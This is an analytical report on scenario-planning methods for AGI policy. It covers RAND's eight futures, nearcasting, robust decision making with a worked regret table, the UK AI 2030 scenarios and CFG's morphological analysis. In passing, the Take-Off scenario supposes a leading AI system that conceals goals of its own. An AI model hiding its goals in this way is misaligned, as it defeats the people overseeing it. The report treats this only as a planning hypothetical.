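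### RAND's eight futures for AGI

Assumption-based planning works best on a mature plan, and few governments have one for AGI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) adapted the method by starting from possible outcomes. They defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and assumed it is possible and would transform the world. They drafted scenarios from existing writing, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them. They chose futures by the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

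The scenarios differ in whether several actors race to develop AGI or one leads, and in who gains power as a result:

| | The United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage (China dominates) | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

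After each short story, Pavel and colleagues examine the assumptions behind it. In the first story, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. This requires the allies to keep cooperating, because the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. Private companies have to find AGI profitable enough to keep paying for it, or the government would have to invest far more. Developers also have to keep the systems under control.

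The scenario also assumes that being ahead brings a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is unclear, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits. This assumption should matter a lot to a government deciding on export controls, because the controls reduce its companies' sales and strain its alliances. They could matter for years if catching up takes enormous computing power, but they achieve very little if a follower can catch up using few chips.

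The grid is less helpful for that decision because its columns are results. For an official who wants to know whether export controls would work, success is already assumed in the column heading. Pavel and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so readers have to bring their own plan and check it against the lists of assumptions. They also warn that their interviewees were mainly AI experts, who may have given technical factors too much weight.

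### Ghost scenarios and nearcasting

The Oxford method takes its assumptions from the ghost scenario that managers already hold, and Ramirez and colleagues challenge only a few of those assumptions. At Fazer, interviews with senior managers produced 15 assumptions, which the planners and the management team narrowed to three or four. At Unum, planners listed assumptions from strategy documents, board minutes and company announcements, and the strategy director picked two, one about AI's effect on jobs and the other about government intervention.

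Working on two assumptions instead of fifteen saves time. Unum began in January 2025 and presented its scenarios to executives in March, before a draft strategy was due in May. At the workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims about AI and jobs, and mapped a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given outcome by 2040. That date was ten years past the strategy's 2030 horizon, so that groups would think beyond the next budget.

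Because managers approve the list of assumptions to question, it may leave out those that everyone in the room holds or that would embarrass the chief executive. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders and admitting that it contains only what the planners could think of, since newcomers often spot what is missing. Ramirez and colleagues report that both companies, Fazer and Unum, found the work valuable, but two of the four authors are the managers who were involved in it.

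In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed another way to limit the assumptions, which he called nearcasting. It means answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if the key events will happen in a world otherwise much like today's. This avoids having to guess what computers, companies or governments will look like decades from now. In one essay he imagined that a company called Magma expected to be able to build transformative AI within about a year, using methods already known, and worked out what it should do to keep the system safe.

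The labour ministry could do the same by supposing that AI can do most remote work by next spring. Its staff, its software and the law would be the same as today, so officials could say quite precisely which office would fail first. If AI takes 20 years instead, much of the answer will be out of date, but the ministry will have had time to redo the exercise. Nearcasting is therefore most informative about the case that leaves the least time to prepare. It can mislead when the problem would change in the years before AGI, for example if most office workers became self-employed.

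### Running a plan through many futures

All these methods depend on people choosing a handful of futures, and they may choose badly. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed a method called robust decision making, which uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts first specify the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the measures by which people would judge the results, and a model of how these are related. They then test a proposed plan against every combination of uncertainties they have chosen and look for what its failures have in common.

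Suppose the ministry's analysts choose ten possible rates of job displacement, ten rates at which claims offices can hire, and ten possible shares of displaced workers who qualify for benefits. That gives 1,000 futures. The plan to wait might fail in 180 of them, nearly all with fast displacement and slow hiring, whatever share of workers qualified. The analysts would then write a scenario about fast displacement and slow hiring, and could leave out eligibility. They would be choosing the scenario's assumptions after testing the plan, based on where it failed.

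Lempert and colleagues look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. They applied this method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They examined fixed near-term policies that kept to the present course, slightly sped up environmental progress or made a crash effort, and found that none was robust. Policies that adjusted to new information did better. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

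This helps when people can't agree on probabilities. An economist who expects slow displacement and one who expects fast displacement may never settle their argument, but both can accept a plan that works on either assumption. The method needs a model, though. Water agencies can use models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a tested model of an economy with AGI. If the ministry's model leaves out an important effect, such as displaced workers starting new firms, all 1,000 futures leave it out too. Without a tested model, a small table worked out by hand may be nearly as good.

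### A worked example

Suppose the ministry can wait, build monitoring capacity, or make a large commitment by rebuilding the whole unemployment insurance system now. Monitoring capacity means a team that tracks layoffs and AI use and has plans ready for a surge in claims. AI progress may be slow, continue at its recent pace, or become very fast. The table gives an invented payoff for each option in each case, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff in the same column.

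| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −20 (26) | 26 |
| Build monitoring capacity | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| Make a large commitment | 2 (8) | 6 (1) | 6 (0) | 8 |

If progress is very fast, the best option is the large commitment, which yields 6. Waiting yields −20, so its regret is 6 − (−20) = 26. The other regrets are calculated in the same way. Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, 6, so a ministry that wants to limit its worst mistake should choose it. The ministry can make this choice without estimating probabilities.

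A ministry that is willing to use probabilities can find out how far they matter. Take only the slow and very fast cases, and let *p* be the probability of slow progress. The expected payoffs are:

- Wait: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Build monitoring capacity: 8*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 8*p*
- Make a large commitment: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*

Monitoring beats the large commitment when 8*p* > 6 − 4*p*, which means *p* > 1/2. It beats waiting when 8*p* > 30*p* − 20, which means *p* < 10/11, or about 91%. Monitoring is therefore the best choice when the probability of slow progress is between 50% and about 91%. Two people who put that probability at 60% and 85% disagree considerably about AI, but both should choose monitoring.

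If the ministry treats the expert panel's answers in the surveys described earlier (28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid) as rough probabilities for the three columns, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.2, monitoring 5.7 and the large commitment 4.9. With the superforecasters' lower figure for rapid progress, waiting has an expected payoff of about 3.7, monitoring 6.5 and the large commitment 4.2. Monitoring has the highest expected payoff in both cases, so the ministry would gain nothing from settling which group is right.

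In general, an assumption belongs in the exercise only if changing it could change the choice. For a ministry minimising its largest regret, the payoff of −20 for waiting hardly matters, although it is the most alarming number in the table. If it were −200, the ministry would still reject waiting and choose monitoring. The payoff of 0 for monitoring under very fast progress matters much more. If it fell to −3, monitoring's largest regret would be 9 and the ministry would choose the large commitment instead. The ministry should therefore spend its research time on whether a monitoring team could still do anything useful if progress were very fast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also filters the parameters it uses to build scenarios.

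Testing assumptions one at a time can miss how they interact. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of someone who would prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and would also prefer it to be easy to make safe. If it is easy to make safe, this person might want it sooner. The group also describes an analysis of EU competition law whose factors could combine in 486 ways. The researchers examined most of the factors separately, which was practical but couldn't show how those factors interacted. The ministry should at least test the pairs of assumptions that seem likely to interact, such as fast displacement and slow hiring.

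Minimising the largest regret has a weakness too, because adding an option the ministry would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that yields nothing under slow or continued progress and 15 under very fast progress. The best payoff under very fast progress is now 15, so the largest regret rises to 15 for monitoring and 9 for the large commitment, and it is 10 for the crash programme. Under this rule, the ministry should now switch from monitoring to the large commitment, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. A ministry that uses the rule has to be careful about which options it lists, and it should check the answer against rough probabilities if it has any.

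### Conditional questions and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. Knowing that there is a 20% chance of mass layoffs by 2030 doesn't help a minister choose between two budgets. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which specify what the government does. For example, a ministry might ask how long people would wait for payment if workers were displaced quickly, with and without a new claims system. The difference between the two answers is the system's estimated effect on waiting times.

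Convergence Analysis points out that scenario work can also show which forecasts are worth commissioning. In the two-case version of the example, a useful forecast would show whether the probability of very fast progress is below 9%, between 9% and 50%, or above 50%.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. They say assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision if AI systems could complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to observe the second trigger because AI companies hold the relevant records, but they can compare the first with a public measurement.

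In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take roughly 1.6 more doublings. If the trend holds, models will get there in a little under six months, around May 2027.

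Reaching 80 hours on METR's scale would not settle whether the trigger had been met. A model with that time horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and a client who commissions a two-week project expects a higher success rate. Real projects also have vague requirements and customers who change their minds, whereas METR's figure comes from tasks whose answers it can check. Sarma and colleagues don't specify a success rate. If the ministry wants to use this trigger, it should choose one now, such as success on 16 of 20 projects that each took a skilled engineer at least 80 hours. Otherwise its officials will argue about the definition when they should be reviewing the plan.

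Dewar's timing test makes this more urgent. If the trigger is likely to be met within about six months and a new claims system takes two years to build, the ministry can't use the trigger to decide when to start. It can still use the trigger for quicker steps, such as training tax officials or bringing forward a vote on emergency funding.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and topped benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy changed little after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore want indicators to inform continuing assessment. That is sensible, but officials can easily ignore an assessment that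 commits them to nothing, which may be why the earlier milestones had so little effect. A government could promise to publish a decision within, say, 60 days of a trigger, and leave open what the decision will be.

The kind of trigger should also depend on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before the model goes on sale. They would fund research and training continuously. The labour-market response could wait for measured job losses, as in the ministry's first exercise.

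### Planning for the worst or for resilience

The hardest disagreement is over how much the very fast case should influence policy. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue for taking that case seriously whatever one believes about AI's prospects. They say events could force decisions on national security leaders within this decade, so leaders should prepare for the trade-offs and find practical steps to take now. They expect some ideas that look unnecessary today to seem obvious in hindsight. The text is more moderate than its title, since they call for adaptable plans and humility about rival strategies.

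RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces the initiative behind much of this work, gives a similar reason for treating AI that matches or exceeds people as a credible possibility. Assuming otherwise would leave the United States and humanity too exposed if that assumption proved wrong. This argument rests on the harm a mistake could do, so it can hold even if such AI is fairly unlikely.

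Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly even when technology improves quickly. METR's figures are consistent with this, since they measure what models can do rather than how fast employers change. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the general ability to absorb and recover from unpredicted shocks. This includes stronger defences for critical infrastructure, better incident reporting and more than one supplier of important systems. They object especially to drastic measures such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, those restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure, which could make disasters other than the one they were meant to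 prevent more likely.

Sarma and colleagues see merit in the arguments both for preparing early for AGI and against excessive precaution. Failing to prepare for AGI in the early 2030s could lead to an obvious catastrophe, while early investment in expertise and testing would keep much of its value even if AGI came in 2050. But excessive precaution also does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the companies that were never founded or the research that was never done. They add that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

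There may also be more than one worst case. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a Canadian workshop, recommends preparing for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It lists dangers including attacks by people who misuse AI and the economic and military decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. A strict licensing law might reduce the first danger and increase the second.

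Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to turn this kind of polarised argument into work on concrete strategies. Both sides could support a government team that can test new models, and better defences against cyberattacks, since these help whether AI progress is fast or slow. Sarma and colleagues' division by policy area also narrows the disagreement. It is reasonable to assume short timelines for security measures, where a single failure may be irreversible, and to rely more on observation where harm builds up over years.

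The ministry can use its payoff table to see what remains in dispute. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might say that the large commitment would do real damage if progress were slow, and lower its payoff in that case from 2 to −10. In the two-case version, the large commitment would then beat monitoring only if very fast progress were more than 75% likely. A worst-case planner might reply that a monitoring team would only watch a very fast crisis happen, and lower monitoring's payoff in that case from 0 to −15. If that is the only change, monitoring is not the best choice at any probability. The large commitment is best unless slow progress is more than about 76% likely, in which case waiting is best. The argument for a moderate, adaptive policy therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a government would have time to act on what it learned.

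## Sets of contrasting futures built by combining uncertainties

The futures in the labour ministry's payoff table differ only in how fast AI progresses. By 2030 the world could also differ in who controls the best systems, whether those systems behave as intended, how many employers use them and whether governments cooperate. Some of these uncertainties matter mainly in combination. For example, fast progress might do a great deal of harm to a benefits system only if employers also adopt AI quickly.

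Morphological analysis suits this kind of problem because it starts from every possible combination of outcomes. The British government and the Centre for Future Generations have applied it to AI, and both explained enough of their choices for outsiders to check them.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, officials listed 27 uncertain factors, from chip shortages to public sentiment, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. For access, large technology companies own the leading models and control who can use them in one outcome, while start-ups and open-source developers run powerful models of their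 own in the other.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other scales, looking for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. Excluding one pair has a large effect. If high capability can't go with open access, all eight combinations that contain both disappear, whatever they assume about safety, use and cooperation. Four exclusions can be enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13, which is how many the team had left. Experts then voted for the most diverse and interesting ones, and five became scenarios:

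- Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which powerful open-source models cause accidents and help criminals
- AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which companies automate jobs and the public turns against them
- AI "Wild West", with many moderately capable systems and a trade in malicious tools
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, in which society depends on a system too general for anyone to test fully
- AI Disappoints, in which progress is slower than investors had hoped

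The resulting scenarios are more varied than the experts' judgements would suggest. In the workshops, the experts thought low capability fitted best with open access and weak safety, because smaller developers would catch up with slow leaders and many small systems would be hard to regulate. Yet AI Disappoints, the only low-capability scenario, scores 1 out of 5 for openness of access and 4 for safety. They also thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, but Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5 for both capability and openness. These mismatches aren't necessarily a mistake, because a set made up of the most natural combinations would have tested the government's plans mainly against futures its officials already expected. But the fact that a scenario survived the screening is only weak evidence that it is likely.

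### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced its 2023 set in June 2026. It keeps the five uncertainties, with some new names, and adds labour displacement as a sixth. The 2023 set included displacement in "use", although firms can use AI widely and still keep their staff. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores can combine in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways. The Office describes its screening and vote only for the 2023 set. For the 2026 set, it rewrote the old scenarios with new evidence, merged two of them and added a more hopeful one.

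| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and new designs, and employers give AI little freedom to act. AI is equally limited in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best proprietary ones, so small firms and criminals both benefit. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. AI can also do most remote work in Transformation Economy, where two American companies supply most users,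 firms replace large numbers of office workers, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals of its own.

The Government Office for Science left new UK government action out of all five scenarios so that departments could add a policy of their own and see what it changed. If Transformation Economy already contained a national retraining programme, the labour ministry couldn't tell how much worse things would have been without it. The rule is hard to follow completely. In Augmented Growth, Britain's allies agree on safety standards with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, so the most secure future in the set seems to depend partly on a British decision.

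The rule also makes the futures look worse than they may turn out to be. The Government Office for Science acknowledged in 2023 that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, and it deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities.

The scenarios have no likelihoods attached either. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. It doesn't directly explain why, but it does say that more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Nobody could divide 100% among the five scenarios anyway, because the Office expects the real future to mix elements of several or move from one to another. The Office still makes some judgements of likelihood. For example, one of its key findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate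 the most advanced AI, which suggests that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at that level, is less likely.

Suppose the labour ministry tests its plan to wait until claims rise before hiring more claims staff. The plan would probably work in Slow Burn, where job losses stay in junior and routine roles, and in Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier, layoffs in technology, finance and professional services would strain it. It would fail in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where large and sudden layoffs begin in 2029 and only half of the people replaced find new work. The ministry learns from this that its plan can't cope with sudden displacement. It can't conclude that the plan has a 40% chance of failing just because it fails in two of the five scenarios, since the Office could as easily have written one scenario of sudden displacement, or four.

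The set also lacks a scenario that matters to this ministry, in which very capable AI spreads slowly. The Office acknowledges that law, cost or habit could cause this, but adoption is 4 or 5 in all three scenarios with a capability of 3 or more. Nothing in the set resembles the future that Narayanan and Kapoor think most likely, in which AI changes the economy over decades.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

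The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of futures it completed in April 2025. It chose 25 parameters for their relevance to decisions, then cut them to nine by filtering for causal independence.

A parameter was relevant if it could change a major choice, such as where to direct billions in investment, what an international agreement should contain or what safety researchers should work on. The filter for causal independence was meant to ensure that each of the nine added something of its own, so CFG removed factors that act mainly through another parameter. A global recession, for example, would matter mostly because it would cut AI companies' funding and so make it less likely that AI automates AI research, which was already on the list. CFG also removed factors that are mainly results, such as job losses, which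 depend on how autonomously AI can work.

That makes the list awkward for a labour ministry, because it treats the ministry's main problem as a by-product and leaves it out. The British decision to give labour displacement its own scale would suit the ministry better. Someone negotiating a treaty on AI development might well prefer CFG's version, so the choice of independent factors depends on who will use the scenarios.

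The nine remaining parameters are yes-or-no questions, most of them with a numerical threshold:

- Can AI agents reliably carry out common, well-defined office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
- Are safeguards on proprietary models and biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people?
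- Does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can the public download a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage?
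- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on AI development?

These answers can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Excluding one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128, and excluding a set of three removes 64. CFG examined pairs and triplets of answers in this way and gave its reasons for several exclusions.

CFG removed worlds with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. On a literal reading of the definitions, this exclusion would also remove a future in which China leads by a year, which American and European officials might particularly want to examine. The exclusion makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a company that is a year ahead of everyone can't also be less than a year ahead of China. But if the front-runner is Chinese, an American developer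 that has fallen behind still counts as less than a year ahead, so both conditions can hold at once.

CFG also excluded arms races in worlds where AI has not automated AI research, because it thought governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. But two governments that only expected those gains could still launch the very large projects that CFG's definition of an arms race requires of both sides. The United States began the Manhattan Project before anyone had built an atomic bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first.

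CFG also dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It said it did not consider them unlikely, but it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This makes sense for a team looking for dangers, but it can mislead a minister deciding whether to restrict such models. If every scenario with these models also includes large-scale misuse, the minister may conclude that the models lead to misuse, when the team left out the scenarios without it. The minister would also need to know what small firms and researchers gain from the models in the omitted scenarios. The British Open Frontier scenario at least includes both cheap business software and cyberattacks.

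The codes CFG prints for this exclusion appear to be reversed. They combine powerful open-weight models with inadequate safeguards, which is the case CFG wanted to keep. A team working by hand would hardly notice the error, but a computer following the codes would have deleted the wrong 128 combinations.

The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, as many as it thought readers could handle. It merged versions of a story when changing an answer made little difference to the decisions in it. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The Plateau, for example, can end in A Bright Winter, where developers stop building larger models after a disappointing training run in 2027, or in Decentralised Mayhem, where cyberattacks and slower development hold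 back progress.

CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than which future was most probable.

### Opinions inside the consistency check

CFG filters its parameters for causal independence and checks combinations of answers for consistency. These two steps conflict, because if the parameters were fully independent, no answer would make another much less plausible, and few combinations would need removing. The consistency check also depends heavily on what the team believed about AI.

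Before any exclusions, AI automates AI research in half of the 512 combinations. CFG then dropped arms races without that automation. It also dropped worlds with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align AI with its developers' goals, because it thought alignment would matter less if AI stayed weaker. Taken literally, these two exclusions cut the 256 combinations without automated research to 64 and leave the other 256 untouched. Worlds with slower progress therefore fall from half of the set to a fifth, and alignment is solved in all that remain. The team's later choices made the published set more balanced than that, with both The Plateau and Big AI describing slow or moderate progress.

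Expert reviewers questioned other assumptions too. CFG first assumed that a government-backed AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers thought the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so Arms Race now has an ending for each view.

The British reports are easier to compare, because the same office judged many of the same pairs twice. In 2023 the Government Office for Science reported that experts thought low capability fitted best with weak safety, because misuse could grow even if AI improved slowly, especially if there were many weaker systems that were hard to regulate. In 2026 the Office linked low capability with higher security and gave almost the same explanation, though that explanation better supports the 2023 conclusion. Its view of adoption also changed. In 2023 it paired high use with control by large companies, which are good at selling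 technology to everyone. In 2026 it paired high adoption with wide access to models, though it added that a concentrated market could also produce high adoption.

Both views of adoption are reasonable, and so are both views of security, which makes it difficult to use them to rule out any combination. If one team in 2023 had excluded widespread adoption with open access, and another in 2026 had excluded widespread adoption with concentrated ownership, each would have discarded a different quarter of the combinations for the sake of consistency.

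Some inconsistencies are real, such as the score of only 3 for use in the 2023 scenario about workforce disruption. In 2026 the Office raised the equivalent score to 5, because many firms have to adopt AI before it can displace workers across the economy. Unlike the claim about arms races, which follows from an opinion about what governments would do, this correction follows from how displacement works.

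Scenario teams could sort the combinations they exclude into separate lists of contradictory, implausible and uninteresting ones. Groups that disagree about AI could then draw up the implausible list separately and compare results. If only one group excludes arms races without automated research, that disagreement is worth exploring in a scenario. CFG's reasons are open to criticism here largely because CFG published them, and many teams do not publish theirs.

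### A slow future overtaken in four months

The range of each scale matters at least as much as the combinations. On the 2026 British capability scale, a score of 1 represents the least progress that the Government Office for Science considered plausible by 2030. The Office meant AI at this level to be substantially more capable than the AI of mid-2026. It supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both assume this level. The Office does not list mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts until the middle level of capability.

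By the end of October, this description was out of date for mathematics and computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

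On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which many results in computer science depended. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true together, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a machine-checked proof accompanied the result and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

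The Office made no exception for mathematics, so its two slow scenarios, as written, describe a 2030 in which AI is in one important respect less capable than it was in October 2026. The Office could reply that by "breakthroughs" it mainly meant discoveries in fields such as medicine and materials, where AI has to wait for experiments. People had also chosen the problems that OpenAI's model worked on, and the model made progress on only about 9% of them. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The lowest setting also has other features that a proof can't refute: AI isn't fully reliable, struggles with long, open-ended tasks and doesn't go on learning after its release.

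The first set became outdated in the same way. Its lowest setting for 2030 was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight, but by 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little intervention. At the upper end, the 2023 set treated AI that improves itself into a superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. Rapid self-improvement now drives Take-Off, one of the Office's five main scenarios.

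Thresholds in yes-or-no questions also go out of date. CFG calls an open-weight model powerful if it took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train. It estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, and even its slowest scenario initially assumes growth by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace the largest run passes the threshold within a year. Once open-weight developers catch up, the answer is yes in almost any future, so the question no longer distinguishes between scenarios.

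A better lower limit for capability would be what the best existing systems can already do, including any unreleased ones known outside the companies. Developers rarely lose an ability they have demonstrated, so "no further progress" is about as slow as a scenario needs to be. Governments or companies might restrict access to the best systems, but that belongs on the access scale. Since Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress, it also seems sensible to leave more room at the top of the range than a panel would at first.

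Using a single capability score is also part of the problem. AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics, because developers can train it on reliable feedback. The Government Office for Science distinguishes these tasks from others but puts both on one scale. If the two had separate scales, the October results would have changed one score and left the other uncertain.

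The writers could also say in advance what would make a scenario obsolete. For Slow Burn, a suitable signpost would have been an AI system settling a major open problem without human guidance. The Office would then have known in October that two of its scenarios needed revision, without waiting for a complete new edition. About 31 months passed between the 2023 summit and the 2026 report, long enough for AI's time horizon to double eight or nine times at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling.

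The labour ministry can keep Slow Burn, but it should check which conclusions depended on the outdated assumption. Job losses stay small in that scenario mainly because AI is too limited to do most jobs, which is now less likely. Slow adoption could produce the same result. If the ministry made that the reason instead, it would have the scenario missing from the British set, in which AI is very capable but employers are slow to use it. England's health department went further when it adapted the set for its own planning, treating high capability as given and using only the three faster scenarios. That looks prudent after October, but it leaves the department without a slow scenario for testing plans whose costs are justified only if progress is fast.

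### Searching for different endings

The British team narrowed its final shortlist by vote, and CFG by discussion. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a computer program for this step. To make the scenarios diverse, the program looks for the largest set of acceptable stories in which no two end the same way.

An analyst first describes the present situation, the actors and their aims, and every event that could occur, with its conditions and effects. The analyst also chooses the drivers, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one scenario from another. The program searches for chains of events up to a fixed length and keeps one for each combination of final values it can reach. It rejects chains in which an actor does something that serves none of its aims, an event is unconnected to the rest, or two incompatible things are true at once. It also rejects chains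 that end as the organisation already expected or change nothing the organisation cares about.

The paper's main example is a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. Its two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. When each scenario is limited to three events, the program finds two. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. A third scenario, with both a war and a divided cartel, needs four events. It counts as one scenario whether the war or the split comes first.

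This deals with part of the consistency problem. In morphological analysis, a panel judges whether an end state seems coherent, while the program checks whether permitted events can lead there from today. If an analyst had included the rule that firms must adopt AI before it replaces their staff, the program could have caught the mistake in the 2023 workforce scenario. But rules can also contain opinions. An analyst who agreed with CFG could make automated research a condition for an arms race, and the program would then never produce an arms race without it.

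Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on two subjects unrelated to AI. They described the situation on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and compared the scenarios with the next five years of news. The first subject was war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. The program reached eight of these, and five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. Three of those five pairs did fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought.

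Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 ≈ 0.022). But the researchers published in October 2026 and presumably had these wars in mind when they selected the countries. Iran also started out hostile to both Israel and the United States, so two events, massing forces and a strike, were enough to put either pair at war in the model. The researchers offer the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

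The program can also reach the right outcome through a strange sequence of events. In its story of the Ukraine war, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support before Russia attacks, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. The set also lacks any scenario in which the war in Ukraine continues while Iran is at war with Israel or the United States, as happened in June 2025. When the researchers allowed seven events, the number of outcomes rose from eight to eleven, and the war in Ukraine appeared alongside a war between Iran and the United States.

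The other subject was disruption to four shipping routes and its effect on companies that depend on them. The results were similarly mixed:

| Route | What the scenarios contained | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | Container ships diverting, as they did from December 2023 | Factory stoppages in January 2024 |
| Port of Baltimore | The closure and diversions of 2024 | Nothing among the outcomes the researchers checked |
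| Panama Canal | A diversion, as in 2024 | Its cause, which was drought, and the use of a railway |
| Strait of Hormuz | Three kinds of disruption, none of which happened by January 2026 | Nothing among the outcomes the researchers checked |

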